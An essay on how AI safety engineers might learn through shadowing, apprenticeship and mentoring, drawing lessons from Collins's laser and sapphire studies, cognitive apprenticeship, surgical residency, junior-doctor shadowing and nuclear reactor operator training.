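# Mentorship, apprenticeship and shadowing in the training of AI safety engineers

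## What shadowing, apprenticeship and mentoring are, and what they pass on

Shadowing, apprenticeship and mentoring are ways of learning a job beside people who already do it. Hospitals, nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres train newcomers this way, and let them work alone only after someone has watched them do the actual job. AI safety engineering is a much younger occupation with no long-settled training route, so it matters how much newcomers can learn from the people already doing it, and how quickly. An AI safety engineer builds, tests or runs the systems that keep AI models from causing harm: evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), monitors that check a model's behaviour in use, and safeguards that block dangerous requests.

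Two questions separate the arrangements: who does the work, and who answers for it if it goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | The practitioner, while the trainee watches | The practitioner |
| Reverse shadowing | The trainee, while the practitioner watches and can step in | The practitioner |
| Apprenticeship | The trainee, under supervision | The supervisor at first, then the trainee for more and more of it |
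| Mentoring | The trainee, often on a project of their own | Usually the trainee; the mentor guides the work and judges it |

A sign-off is the formal decision that a trainee may do a task unsupervised, and it transfers responsibility from the supervisor to the trainee. Real schemes mix shadowing, apprenticeship and mentoring, and people use the terms loosely. Someone who spends five months on a project and talks to a mentor every week has had a mentored placement. Spending five months watching an engineer work would be shadowing, and would probably teach different things.

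### One evaluation, from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer network without help. An engineer builds a small practice network with a known weakness, seals it off from the internet, gives the model a command line and a goal, and writes a program that checks whether the model reached the goal. She runs the test 50 times, and the model succeeds in 3 of them.

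The measured rate is 6%, but because of chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16% (a 95% confidence interval). A formula covers that uncertainty, but other problems are harder to assess. The model may have failed in a dozen runs because a command timed out. It may have refused the task in others, which is evidence of its willingness, not its ability. The checking program may have missed a break-in by a route she never thought of, or the three successes may all have come from a password that somebody left in a file. To find out, she reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, and decides whether to report the number, repair the test or throw it away.

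Much of that could go on a checklist, but knowing which transcripts to open first, or when a result looks suspiciously clean, is harder to write down.

Safety research requires a different kind of judgement. A researcher has to decide whether to measure break-ins at all or spend the next six months on another question. People in the field call this ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing "research taste". Many people do both jobs, and titles don't reliably show who does which. An engineer often learns within days whether she was right about a broken test, while a researcher may wait a year or more to learn whether a question was any good. The engineer's judgement is therefore probably easier to learn by sitting next to someone.

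### What the written instructions left out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully write down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins looked for it in laboratories.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of a new gas laser between laboratories. The TEA laser ran at atmospheric pressure, while earlier designs had stalled at about half that, and a Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by checking whether its laser worked. Building one was not a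 huge project, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Researchers at the laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or the two laboratories had exchanged people. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer stay. Contact with a well-informed person was not enough. Twice he heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

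Some of the gap was ordinary secrecy. The university laboratories saw one another as rivals, and a few scientists admitted to answering every question while volunteering nothing. In the more interesting cases, the source held nothing back but still left out something important, without knowing it was important. One of the Canadians could see that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. He noticed this only because he had built lasers before. Another laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One recipient found the shapes impossible to make. A second British group filed them roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

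Helping others took time away from researchers' own work. The most advanced British laboratory became harder to reach as enquiries increased, and one of the inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his own development programme for a year.

The study is small, and Collins himself says that the case suits his argument unusually well. The field was new, so few of the scientists had learned the craft as students, and the knowledge was built into hardware he could see. Still, whether a laser works is a clear test, and nobody in the study built a working one from the papers alone.

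### Three weeks beside an expert

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), examined the transfer more closely. The quality factor, Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. It equals πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. For some twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. The small samples rang at around 40 kHz, which gives a τ of nearly an hour. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had achieved a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which gives a τ of under seven minutes at the same frequency.

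The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times how long the vibration takes to die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so a clumsy set-up makes a good crystal seem worse than it is.

Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Once Chekhov had gone, the Glasgow team tried twenty suspensions over three weeks on a crystal he had left them and reached only 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks and found that the crystal was worse than he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, the group worked about ninety hours in a week, and the reading passed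 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

They learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, and to use fine silk instead of steel piano wire. They replaced laboratory grease with lard, or with skin grease, which Chekhov applied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose. They also pumped the chamber for half as long during exploratory runs, so they could do more of them. By their own account, the most important thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed on it, but Chekhov would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed one.

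Collins sorts what contact can pass on into five kinds:

- concealed knowledge, which the expert keeps back or a journal has no room for;
- mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't know to ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which people can show but not describe, such as how much grease is enough;
- unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something important without realising it and the visitor copies the habit, equally unaware;
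- uncognizable knowledge, such as the ability to form a sentence in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

He found none of the last kind passing between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the general language of their science. The case is therefore a limited guide to training, because the three weeks they spent together, spread over a year, closed a gap between professionals, and a beginner has more to learn.

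### Starting with the buttons

*Situated Learning* (1991), a book by the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, is about how outsiders become insiders. Lave and Wenger call this process legitimate peripheral participation. The newcomer has an accepted place in the real work but takes on only a small part of it at first. The book's cases, many of which Artyom reproduces in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, include tailors in West Africa whose apprenticeships averaged five years. An apprentice started at the end of the process, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later learned to cut the cloth. Handling nearly finished garments showed him how the pieces fit together, and a badly sewn button wouldn't ruin the cloth as a bad cut would. In evaluation work, a newcomer might similarly start by reading transcripts and marking the runs that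 broke, long before designing a test.

US Navy quartermasters, who plot a ship's position, go through a stage of training that amounts to reverse shadowing. After several months aboard, a novice stands watch "under instruction", doing the whole job while an experienced colleague stays on hand to help or take over.

The theory gives teaching a small role. In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (posted online in 2015), Lave argues that masters matter mainly because they give newcomers access to the work. She is responding to the sociologist Howard Becker, who thought apprenticeship was flawed because apprentices have to find their own teachers. Her best evidence is a study of Mayan midwives in Yucatán, whose daughters and granddaughters rarely ask questions and learn the practice by running errands, hearing about difficult cases and eventually helping at births. But these girls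 grow up around the work, and few workplaces can give newcomers twenty years to learn this way.

Apprentices can also lack access to the work they need to learn from, as apprentice butchers did in American supermarkets. Managers put them on the meat-wrapping machine, where they earned the most for the shop, and in some shops they couldn't see the cutting from there. An apprentice could stay on the machine for years if no newer apprentice arrived. These apprentices had a proper place in the trade but saw almost nothing of its central skill. A trainee who only labels transcripts could end up in the same position.

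### Making the thinking visible

A tailor's apprentice can watch the cutting, but someone sitting beside an engineer mostly sees her scrolling and has to guess why she stopped at a particular line.

In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Allan Collins, Brown and Newman (1986) addressed this difficulty for schoolteachers. The thinking involved in reading, writing and mathematics is also hidden, so they proposed that teacher and pupil make their thinking visible and then follow the steps of a craft apprenticeship. In modelling, the expert does the task while the learner observes. In coaching, the learner does it while the expert comments and gives whatever support is still needed, which they call scaffolding. In fading, the expert gradually withdraws that support. For the evaluation above, the engineer would read one transcript aloud, saying what she is looking for and what made her suspicious. The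 trainee would then read the next one aloud to her, and later she might check one in ten of the trainee's transcripts.

The American Federation of Teachers' *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later article for teachers, explains the method's last step, exploration, in which learners choose the problem as well as solve it. At this step, engineers would begin to use research taste as well as engineering skill. It comes last because beginners do not know how to explore a subject productively. The article also describes Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics teacher who had students bring him hard problems and tried to solve them in front of the class, sometimes getting badly stuck. His students saw, as the Glasgow physicists had with Chekhov, that the work stays hard even for people who are good at it.

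The data supporting the method come from children. In a pilot study, poor readers took turns with the teacher at questioning and summarising a text, and their comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later their scores had fallen to 60%, but one further session brought them back to 85%. These results are encouraging for teaching by thinking aloud, but reading comprehension at school is very different from professional judgement.

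Collins and colleagues disagree with Lave on one point. In traditional apprenticeship, the demands of the job determine which tasks the learner practises, which they call one of its great inefficiencies. They would choose tasks for their teaching value and order them by difficulty. The example of the butchers supports their view. But Collins and colleagues concede that real work shows learners why a skill is worth having, and that a teacher using made-up exercises has to show this another way.

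### Bad habits, and things that could have been written down

The main objection to learning this way is that an apprentice copies bad habits as well as good ones. If a visitor can pick up a useful habit without either party noticing, as in Collins's fourth kind of knowledge, a useless one can spread the same way. This is an inference, since Collins wrote about habits that helped. But his laser study contains a fair example of an error spread by personal contact. People whose own laser worked passed on the mistaken belief that the electrodes needed exact machining, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. An engineer who always trusts her checking program could pass on that habit just as easily. Classrooms can teach bad habits too. The Navy chiefs preferred recruits with no prior schooling in the job because they didn't want to have to break the habits learned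 there.

Having several masters shows a learner that there is more than one way to do the task, and the AFT article counts this among the strengths of craft apprenticeship. Harry Collins argued in a 2010 book, reviewed by Taber (2013), that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person. If he is right, a trainee should do better in a team than beside a single mentor.

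A second objection is that "tacit" knowledge is often just knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down. Collins accepts much of this. Unrecognised knowledge becomes explicit as a science matures, and someone may eventually package the whole procedure so that it needs no special skill. As a simple improvement to scientific papers, he also recommends that authors record how many months and failed runs a result took, so that readers know how long to persevere.

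Written instructions still have limits. The Moscow group had already published that a fatty film on the thread was important, and had suggested pork fat. They had even printed a diagram with a very short thread, though a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. Glasgow researchers still needed the visits. In the laser case, somebody eventually published thorough instructions, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Collins records that when one American laboratory set out to build from them, its staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

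## How new doctors and surgeons learn under supervision

Surgeons have trained newcomers at their side for centuries, for most of that time as apprentices, and medical researchers have tried harder than most to measure the results. In 1889 William Halsted began a more formal scheme at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Young surgeons came to him after medical school, worked full time in the hospital and took on more responsibility until they could operate alone. According to *Evaluation of Graduates of Residency in Digestive Surgery and Coloproctology*, they spent so much time there that people called them residents, and the training became known as residency.

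*Surgical confidence when operating among residents in surgery* sets out Halsted's three principles, which most surgical programmes still follow. Residents look after patients under a qualified surgeon, study the science behind the diseases they treat, and gain independence in steps. The supervisor is usually a fully qualified specialist, called an attending in the United States and a consultant in Britain, though senior residents also supervise junior ones. Halsted's surgeons chose their own apprentices, but American graduates now go through a national matching system, as *Mentorship in a Surgical Residency* explains, so a supervisor often knows little about a new trainee.

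### One operation, from watching to working alone

Keyhole gallbladder removal is a routine operation, but finding and cutting the right duct is very dangerous. The surgeon works through small cuts, using a camera and long instruments. She has to clip and cut the short duct that drains the gallbladder, then peel the gallbladder off the liver. If she cuts the main bile duct by mistake, the patient may need major surgery to repair it. Such injuries are rare, but *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents*, a 2026 study, cites them as a reason residents need structured training before they do this operation alone.

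Many training schemes grade independence on a five-level scale, which *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* describes. For a gallbladder removal it might work like this:

| Level | Supervision | The resident's part in the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The resident only observes | Watches the surgeon find the duct and explain how she knows it is the right one |
| 2 | Direct, and the supervisor steps in unasked | Operates with the surgeon across the table |
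| 3 | On request, with the supervisor close by | Operates, and calls the surgeon if the anatomy looks wrong |
| 4 | At a distance, or after the event | Operates alone, and the surgeon reviews the case later |
| 5 | The trainee now supervises others | Takes a junior resident through the same operation |

A resident can reach level 2 for one part of an operation at a time. She might begin by peeling the gallbladder off the liver after the surgeon has found and clipped the duct, much as the West African tailors' apprentices began with the buttons. She would learn to do the surgeon's step herself later.

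The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, which is reverse shadowing, the surgeon decides when to take over, but at level 3 the resident has to notice the problem herself and call for help before she cuts anything. A resident with excellent technique who doesn't realise when she is lost could therefore do well at level 2 but be dangerous at level 3.

### A separate decision for each task

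Supervisors using such a scale first have to agree on what they are grading, so medical educators divide a specialty into entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. Each is a piece of work that a supervisor can observe, assess and eventually hand over to a trainee. *Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* contrasts EPAs with competencies, which describe a person's knowledge, skills and attitudes. A supervisor who knows that a resident is careful and well read still has to decide whether to let her remove a gallbladder. The same resident could be at level 4 for that operation and level 1 for a liver resection.

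*Bridging the gap* gives the wording of one such decision, for first-year doctors who assess patients with acute chest pain in an emergency department. Trainees should reach level 3 by the end of their emergency rotation. The supervisor grants this level when she is confident the trainee can do the assessment to an acceptable standard and knows when to ask for help. An early draft required trainees to recognise abnormal test results, and after feedback the developers named the tests (heart tracing, chest X-ray and blood tests). Students and new doctors liked this part of the document best because it set out exactly what they had to know and do.

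Some schemes divide the middle of the scale more finely. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a Taiwanese version for radiographers that splits level 3 into three steps. The supervisor first checks everything the trainee does, then only the key items, and finally the key items only when a check seems necessary. A similar scale would suit someone learning to read evaluation transcripts.

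*Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* (Elsey, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) points out that a minimum number of procedures doesn't by itself make anyone competent, though signing trainees off at a fixed number would be simpler. EPAs still depend on a supervisor's opinion, and two supervisors may disagree. But an EPA does require the supervisor to say which task she trusts the trainee with and how closely she still intends to watch.

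### How much of the work residents do

Many residents finish their training without often having worked independently. *Early Autonomy May Contribute to an Increase in the General Surgical Workforce* cites a 2015 study in which programme directors counted a resident as autonomous if she completed more than 75% of an operation, or its critical steps. The directors agreed that most final-year residents don't fully meet that standard.

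Most evidence of this kind comes from surveys, but surgical robots record who is moving the instruments. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, a 2026 study, used those records to work out the trainee's share of each lung operation. On average, senior trainees accounted for 15% of the distance the instruments travelled and 23% of the time they were in active use. Juniors did much less, and mostly simple steps such as dividing a ligament. Seventh-year trainees did significantly more than sixth-years on only one step, freeing the pulmonary artery, where a slip can be fatal. The surgeons may have held this step back until they had seen the trainee manage easier ones. Lung surgery is an extreme case, though, and a trainee's share of the movement doesn't measure their share of the decisions.

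Other specialties report similar problems. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology*, a 2025 review, cites a 44% fall in the urology cases that residents complete autonomously, and a survey in which 64% of final-year residents said they could not remove part of a kidney with a surgical robot on their own. In general surgery, only 7.7% of residents felt confident doing common procedures independently. The confident residents had done significantly more unassisted cases, but this may be because supervisors give more of them to residents who already seem confident.

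Some of the most quoted figures are less reliable than they seem. The urology review and the paper on early autonomy appear to cite the same survey of directors who take on surgeons for further training after residency. According to the review, 66% of the new arrivals could not operate unsupervised for half an hour, but according to the other paper, 42% of directors held this view of their arrivals.

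Pathologists examine tissue and write diagnoses, which is closer to reading transcripts than surgery is. The body that accredits American residencies recently began to require that residents do some of their work under "oversight", meaning that the supervisor reviews it only after the care has been delivered. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* (2025) surveyed pathology programmes on their progress towards this, and 32 replied. Almost all let senior residents examine and cut up specimens under oversight, but none let them issue the final report that way. The programmes cited billing rules, the structure of the curriculum and worries about patients as obstacles. A resident can therefore spend years preparing diagnoses but not send one out unchecked until after she has qualified.

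Supervisors have several reasons to do the work themselves instead of handing it to trainees. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction* lists patient-safety campaigns, insurers' policies and limits on working hours. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* (2026) adds that residents in British heart surgery now spend less unbroken time with each mentor, which weakens the trust that used to let them operate independently late in training. If this is right, six months with one supervisor may get a trainee further than six months split between four.

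### Shorter shifts in the same working week

American residents used to work shifts of 30 hours or more. In 2003 their accrediting body limited them to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to shifts of 24 hours plus four to hand over patients, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. The European Union limits doctors in training to 48 hours a week. In 2011 the American body limited first-year residents, called interns, to 16 hours at a stretch. Many educators objected that doctors learn by following a patient through an illness, and that an intern who goes home after 16 hours misses how it turns out.

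Two large trials tested the objection. In the FIRST trial, Karl Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 118 general surgery programmes to keep the 2011 rules or use more flexible ones, according to AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017). Patients did no worse under the flexible rules, and residents were about equally satisfied with their education. Residents under the flexible rules were less likely to say they had left in the middle of an operation.

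The second, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes from July 2015 to June 2016. I.M. Matters's *Flexible duty-hour policies associated with higher dissatisfaction among interns* (2018) reports that 31 programmes kept the standard rules, while 32 dropped the limits on shift length and the compulsory rest between shifts. Observers followed interns to see how they spent their time, and the researchers compared exam scores and surveyed trainees and teachers. David Asch, the physician who led the trial, said in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Limiting Work Shifts for Medical Trainees Affects Satisfaction, But Not Educational Outcomes* (2018) that his group had found no important differences in education. However, HealthDay's *Interns less satisfied with flexible residency programs* (2018) reports that interns were more often dissatisfied under the flexible rules, while programme directors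 were more often satisfied.

The researchers compared deaths within 30 days of admission. In the flexible programmes, the rate went from 12.6% in the year before the trial to 12.5% during it (also reported in Physician's Weekly, 2019). In the standard programmes, it fell from 12.7% to 12.2%. The researchers had decided in advance to call the flexible rules no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. They narrowly did so, as the upper limit for the disadvantage was 0.93 points. A one-point difference means one extra death for every hundred patients, and Landrigan and Czeisler (2019) called that threshold unreasonable in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*. The trial could easily have missed a smaller harm that still mattered.

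Neither trial shows how much time on the job a trainee needs. Both groups in iCOMPARE worked up to 80 hours a week, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, so the trial compared two ways of scheduling hours under the same weekly limit. It also lasted only a year, and exam scores and satisfaction are weak predictors of how well someone will later practise alone. Still, the results weaken the claim that doctors can learn only on very long shifts.

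*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled mostly observational studies of shorter shifts. The odds of a patient dying were 11% lower where shifts were shorter, but the results varied enormously between studies. When studies that ran for more than five years were excluded, the difference disappeared outside surgery. Mortality was already falling in many hospitals, so improvements seen in a long before-and-after study may have happened without the new rota. The randomised trials showed no significant effect.

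### Whether the place of training shows later

Asch and his colleagues had earlier looked for the effects of training in the patients whom doctors treat after they qualify. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) used records of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who delivered the babies had trained in 107 residency programmes, 43% of the national total. The researchers ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had a major complication such as a haemorrhage, a serious tear or an infection. After adjustment, the rate was 10.3% for graduates of the top fifth of programmes and 13.6% for graduates of the bottom fifth, a difference of about one complication for every thirty births.

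The adjustment covered the mother's health, insurance and background, the doctor's sex and years of experience, and whether the hospital trained residents itself. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the top and bottom programmes. Any ranking by complication rate would show some gap by chance, but programmes whose graduates had lower rates of one complication tended to have lower rates of the others.

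The best programmes may simply attract the best people, and this is harder to rule out. The researchers tried to test it by adjusting for scores on the medical licensing exams, which doctors usually take near the start of residency. The adjustment hardly changed the ranking. But they had complete scores for only 74% of the doctors, and a written exam may be a poor predictor of who will be good at delivering babies. Graduates of strong programmes may also get jobs in better hospitals, which the adjustment would only partly account for.

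A later paper, *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill* (Epstein, Nicholson and Asch, 2013), followed 1,864 obstetricians from their first year after residency. Their complication rates fell steadily for roughly a decade, by an average of about 0.18 percentage points a year, which adds up to about half the gap between the top and bottom programmes. But the doctors' ranking changed little, and after 15 years those who started in the best quarter still had significantly fewer complications than those who started in the worst. The paper treats first-year results as a stand-in for natural aptitude, but by then each doctor had already spent four years in residency, so the measure mixes aptitude with training.

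As Asch says, the difference between talent and training hardly matters to a patient choosing a doctor. Anyone designing a training scheme needs to tell them apart, though, because a programme that picks talented people will look good even if it teaches them nothing. Few other studies can help with this. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) covered 97 studies, and only Asch's connected where doctors trained with how their patients did later.

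### A few days beside the outgoing doctor

British hospitals use shadowing in the strict sense, but only for a few days. Newly qualified doctors start work on the first Wednesday in August. In June 2012 the Department of Health announced in *Lives will be saved as junior doctors shadow new role* that every new doctor in England would spend at least four paid days shadowing the doctor whose job they were about to take. An earlier study had found that emergency patients admitted on the first Wednesday in August were about 6% more likely to die than those admitted on the last Wednesday in July.

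The announcement relied partly on results from Bristol, which *'From scared to prepared'* (Blencowe, Van Hamel and colleagues, 2015) later reported in full. The Bristol course lasted five days, and new doctors spent two of them shadowing the doctor they would replace. On the other days they practised emergencies in a simulator, went through the most common reasons wards call a doctor, and learned to prescribe safely. Doctors finishing their first year taught the new core of the course, because they remembered best what they had not known when they started. When the new doctors started on the wards, they already knew their patients.

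In 2008 the course was voluntary and unpaid, and 29 of the 39 new doctors attended. In 2009 it was compulsory and paid, and all 39 attended. Four months into the job, the doctors filled in a confidential questionnaire about their mistakes. Reported mistakes fell from 96 in 2008 to 52 in 2009, and the number that caused permanent harm fell from five to one. Blencowe and colleagues put the reduction at 45%, but the government's announcement gave 52%, perhaps because someone misread the 2009 count as a percentage.

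The course probably didn't cause most of that fall, because three-quarters of the 2008 group had already taken it. The ten who skipped it in 2008 reported 23 mistakes between them. Without those, the total would still have been about 73, well above 52. The rest of the drop must have come from something else, such as a better-run course, a stronger group of doctors or less complete reporting.

One encouraging result in the 2008 figures is that doctors who had skipped the course made four of the five mistakes that caused harm, although both groups reported about two harmless mistakes per person. But five is a very small number, and the doctors who skipped a voluntary safety course may have been less careful to begin with. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the two days of shadowing from that of the three days of other teaching.

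The national scheme allowed a much larger test. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* (Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin, 2021) covers 644,018 emergency admissions to English hospitals on the last Wednesday in July or the first Wednesday in August between 2003 and 2019. About 1.2% of these patients died in hospital within a week. The odds of death were 3% higher for the August patients than for the July patients before the scheme, and 6% higher afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither was the change between them.

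Comparing the two Wednesdays allowed for the general fall in hospital deaths, but the estimate was imprecise even with this many admissions. The ratio of the later August effect to the earlier one was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.13. If shadowing had completely removed a 6% excess of deaths, the ratio would have been about 0.94, at the bottom of that range. The study therefore doesn't support the promise that shadowing would save lives, though it can't rule out a small benefit. Deaths are also a crude measure of a new doctor's first week, since most of the mistakes in Bristol harmed nobody.

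New doctors say that induction helps. In Bristol, 24 of the 29 who attended in 2008 felt prepared for their first month, compared with one of the ten who didn't attend. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of induction programmes on foundation doctor preparedness*, a 2021 review, describes another course that concentrated on knowledge of the hospital environment, and this was where new doctors' confidence rose most. This is probably what a few days of shadowing teach best. A graduate who already knows how to treat low blood pressure can learn where the fluids are, how to order a scan and which nurse to ask at night.

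Some hospitals in the scheme gave new doctors four days of shadowing and others gave them two weeks. Comparing the two could also have shown how long shadowing needs to last, but Balinskaite and colleagues didn't do this. There is still no national curriculum for the shadowing period, according to *Improving New Doctors’ Confidence of Starting Work Through Simulation-Based Training* (2025), so what a new doctor sees while shadowing depends largely on the hospital.

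## How nuclear reactor operators train on shift

Trainee reactor operators in the United States have traditionally spent three months on shift as an extra member of the control room crew, compared with the few days that new doctors in England shadow before they start work. The three months are part of a course that lasts up to two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses both the plants and the people who run the reactors. Reactor operators work the controls under the direction of senior reactor operators. The rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, apply to both roles.

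### From the classroom to the control room

Industry guidelines from 2010, since revised, asked candidates for reactor operator to have a high school diploma, three years of power plant experience and six months at the plant where they would work. Time spent running a military reactor can count towards this experience. According to NRC guidance, the plant's own training programme then usually takes 18 to 24 months, and the licensing exams take about two weeks.

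A trainee operator studies the physics of the reactor and its cooling systems in the classroom. She practises start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns in a simulator, which is a working copy of her own plant's control room. She also joins a shift crew as an extra member, so nobody depends on her to run the plant. At first she would mostly watch how the operators take over from the previous shift, read the instruments and carry out routine tests. Later she does an operator's job while the operator stands beside her. Plants call this standing watch "under instruction", as the Navy's quartermasters do. The operator signs for the shifts and tasks the trainee completes.

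Only some of these requirements are law. The table draws partly on *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a list of the NRC's answers to questions about licensing.

| Requirement | Amount | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Work in power plants | 3 years | Industry guidelines (2010 edition) |
| Work at the same plant | 6 months | Industry guidelines (2010 edition) |
| Training programme at the plant | Usually 18 to 24 months | Usual practice |
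| Time on shift as an extra person | 3 months, or a period the plant sets | The plant's own commitment or analysis |
| Significant changes made with the reactor's controls | At least 5 | Federal regulation |

### What a trainee may touch

Under the NRC's *§ 55.13 General exemptions*, a trainee may work a reactor's controls without a licence only "under the direction and in the presence of" a licensed operator or senior operator. eCFR's *§ 53.735 General exemptions*, part of a newer set of rules for commercial plants, keeps the same arrangement. In the regulations, "controls" means the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying down. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type, this includes the control rods, the amount of boron in the cooling water (boron absorbs neutrons and slows the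 reaction) and the load on the turbine.

This is reverse shadowing, and a trainee operator can't go beyond it before the exam. Trainee reactor operators never work the controls alone, whereas a surgical resident may progress to operating with the supervisor down the corridor. Reactor operators gain more independence all at once, when they are licensed, though a senior operator still directs their work.

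Before applying for a licence, the trainee has to make at least five significant changes with the controls, such as raising or lowering the reactor's power by 10%. She has to operate the controls herself, because supervised changes don't count, even for someone training directly for a senior licence. The NRC expects a variety of changes but doesn't require it. It does say that making the same change five times would seem inappropriate.

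Since November 2001, trainees have been able to make these changes on a simulator, provided the plant has shown that the simulator behaves like the real reactor. In principle, a trainee could make all five changes this way. A power change on the simulator must be at least 10%. On the real reactor it can be smaller, to avoid disturbing the plant unnecessarily, but the trainee must clearly see the plant respond.

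### An exam in which things go wrong

The licensing exam has a written paper and an operating test. Part of the operating test is a walk-through, in which the candidate carries out set tasks, some of them in the plant. In others, the usual method doesn't work, perhaps because equipment has failed, and she has to find another way.

One questioner complained to the NRC that putting such surprises in four of ten tasks would train operators to expect the controls to fail, and suggested that two might be fine. The agency replied that the exam must not become predictable, and that some tasks reveal little about a candidate's understanding unless she has to depart from the usual method. An assessor could test an evaluation engineer similarly by giving her ten sets of results without telling her that four were checked by a broken program.

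The other part takes place in the simulator, where examiners watch a crew deal with instrument and equipment failures and then a major emergency. Some tasks are critical, such as shutting the reactor down by hand when it should have shut itself down but hasn't. The chief examiner and the plant agree beforehand on what counts as failing a critical task. The instruments must also show the crew that its action is working, or that the plant is getting worse because it hasn't acted. Examiners usually introduce the smaller failures before the emergency, because failures introduced afterward may give the candidate little to do and so show little about her competence.

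The plant can write the exam, but the NRC reviews it and sends its own examiners to run the operating test. No one at the plant who has seen the exam may coach the candidates, sign off their practical training or stand watch with them. Plants have objected that this rule takes instructors away from teaching and forces plants to employ more staff. The NRC has kept it, partly because the public must be able to trust the result. The rule also gives trainees and the public some protection against a lenient mentor. A small AI safety team would find it hard to follow, since the person best able to design a test may also be the trainee's only mentor.

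A licence also depends on recent practice. Former operators with extensive experience at the same plant or a comparable one can ask to skip the exam if that experience falls within the past two years. After two years, they normally have to retake the whole exam.

### Where the three months came from

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. According to the *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*, Harold Denton, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote to the plants in March 1980 with immediate new requirements. Operators would need three months on shift, and their exams would cover heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics,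 with a pass mark of 80%. Refresher training would become stricter. In November 1980 the NRC included these requirements in its wider plan to prevent another such accident.

According to an NRC examination standard, the plan drew on experience from the accident. But one accident can show that operators were badly prepared without showing whether they needed one, three or six months on shift. Denton's letter came only a year after the accident, which left little time to study the question, so the three-month figure was probably a judgement. So much else changed at the same time that it would also be hard to credit any later improvement in operators' performance to the three months.

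The three-month figure later entered an industry standard and NRC guidance on training. The NRC's examination manual included it through the eleventh edition but not in the twelfth. When asked how much time on shift a candidate now needed, the NRC answered that plants that had committed to three months must keep to it or formally change the commitment. Other plants with an accredited training programme decide for themselves. The NRC attributed the three months to guidelines and standards, and cited no experiment.

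Plants that set their own period of on-shift training have to use what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. Under the legal definition, reproduced by FindLaw, the plant analyses the job, works out what a trained person should be able to do, designs the training around those objectives, tests whether trainees have met them, and revises the training according to how people perform in the job. The NRC suggests that plants setting this period consider how long candidates need to finish their practical tasks and their watches under instruction.

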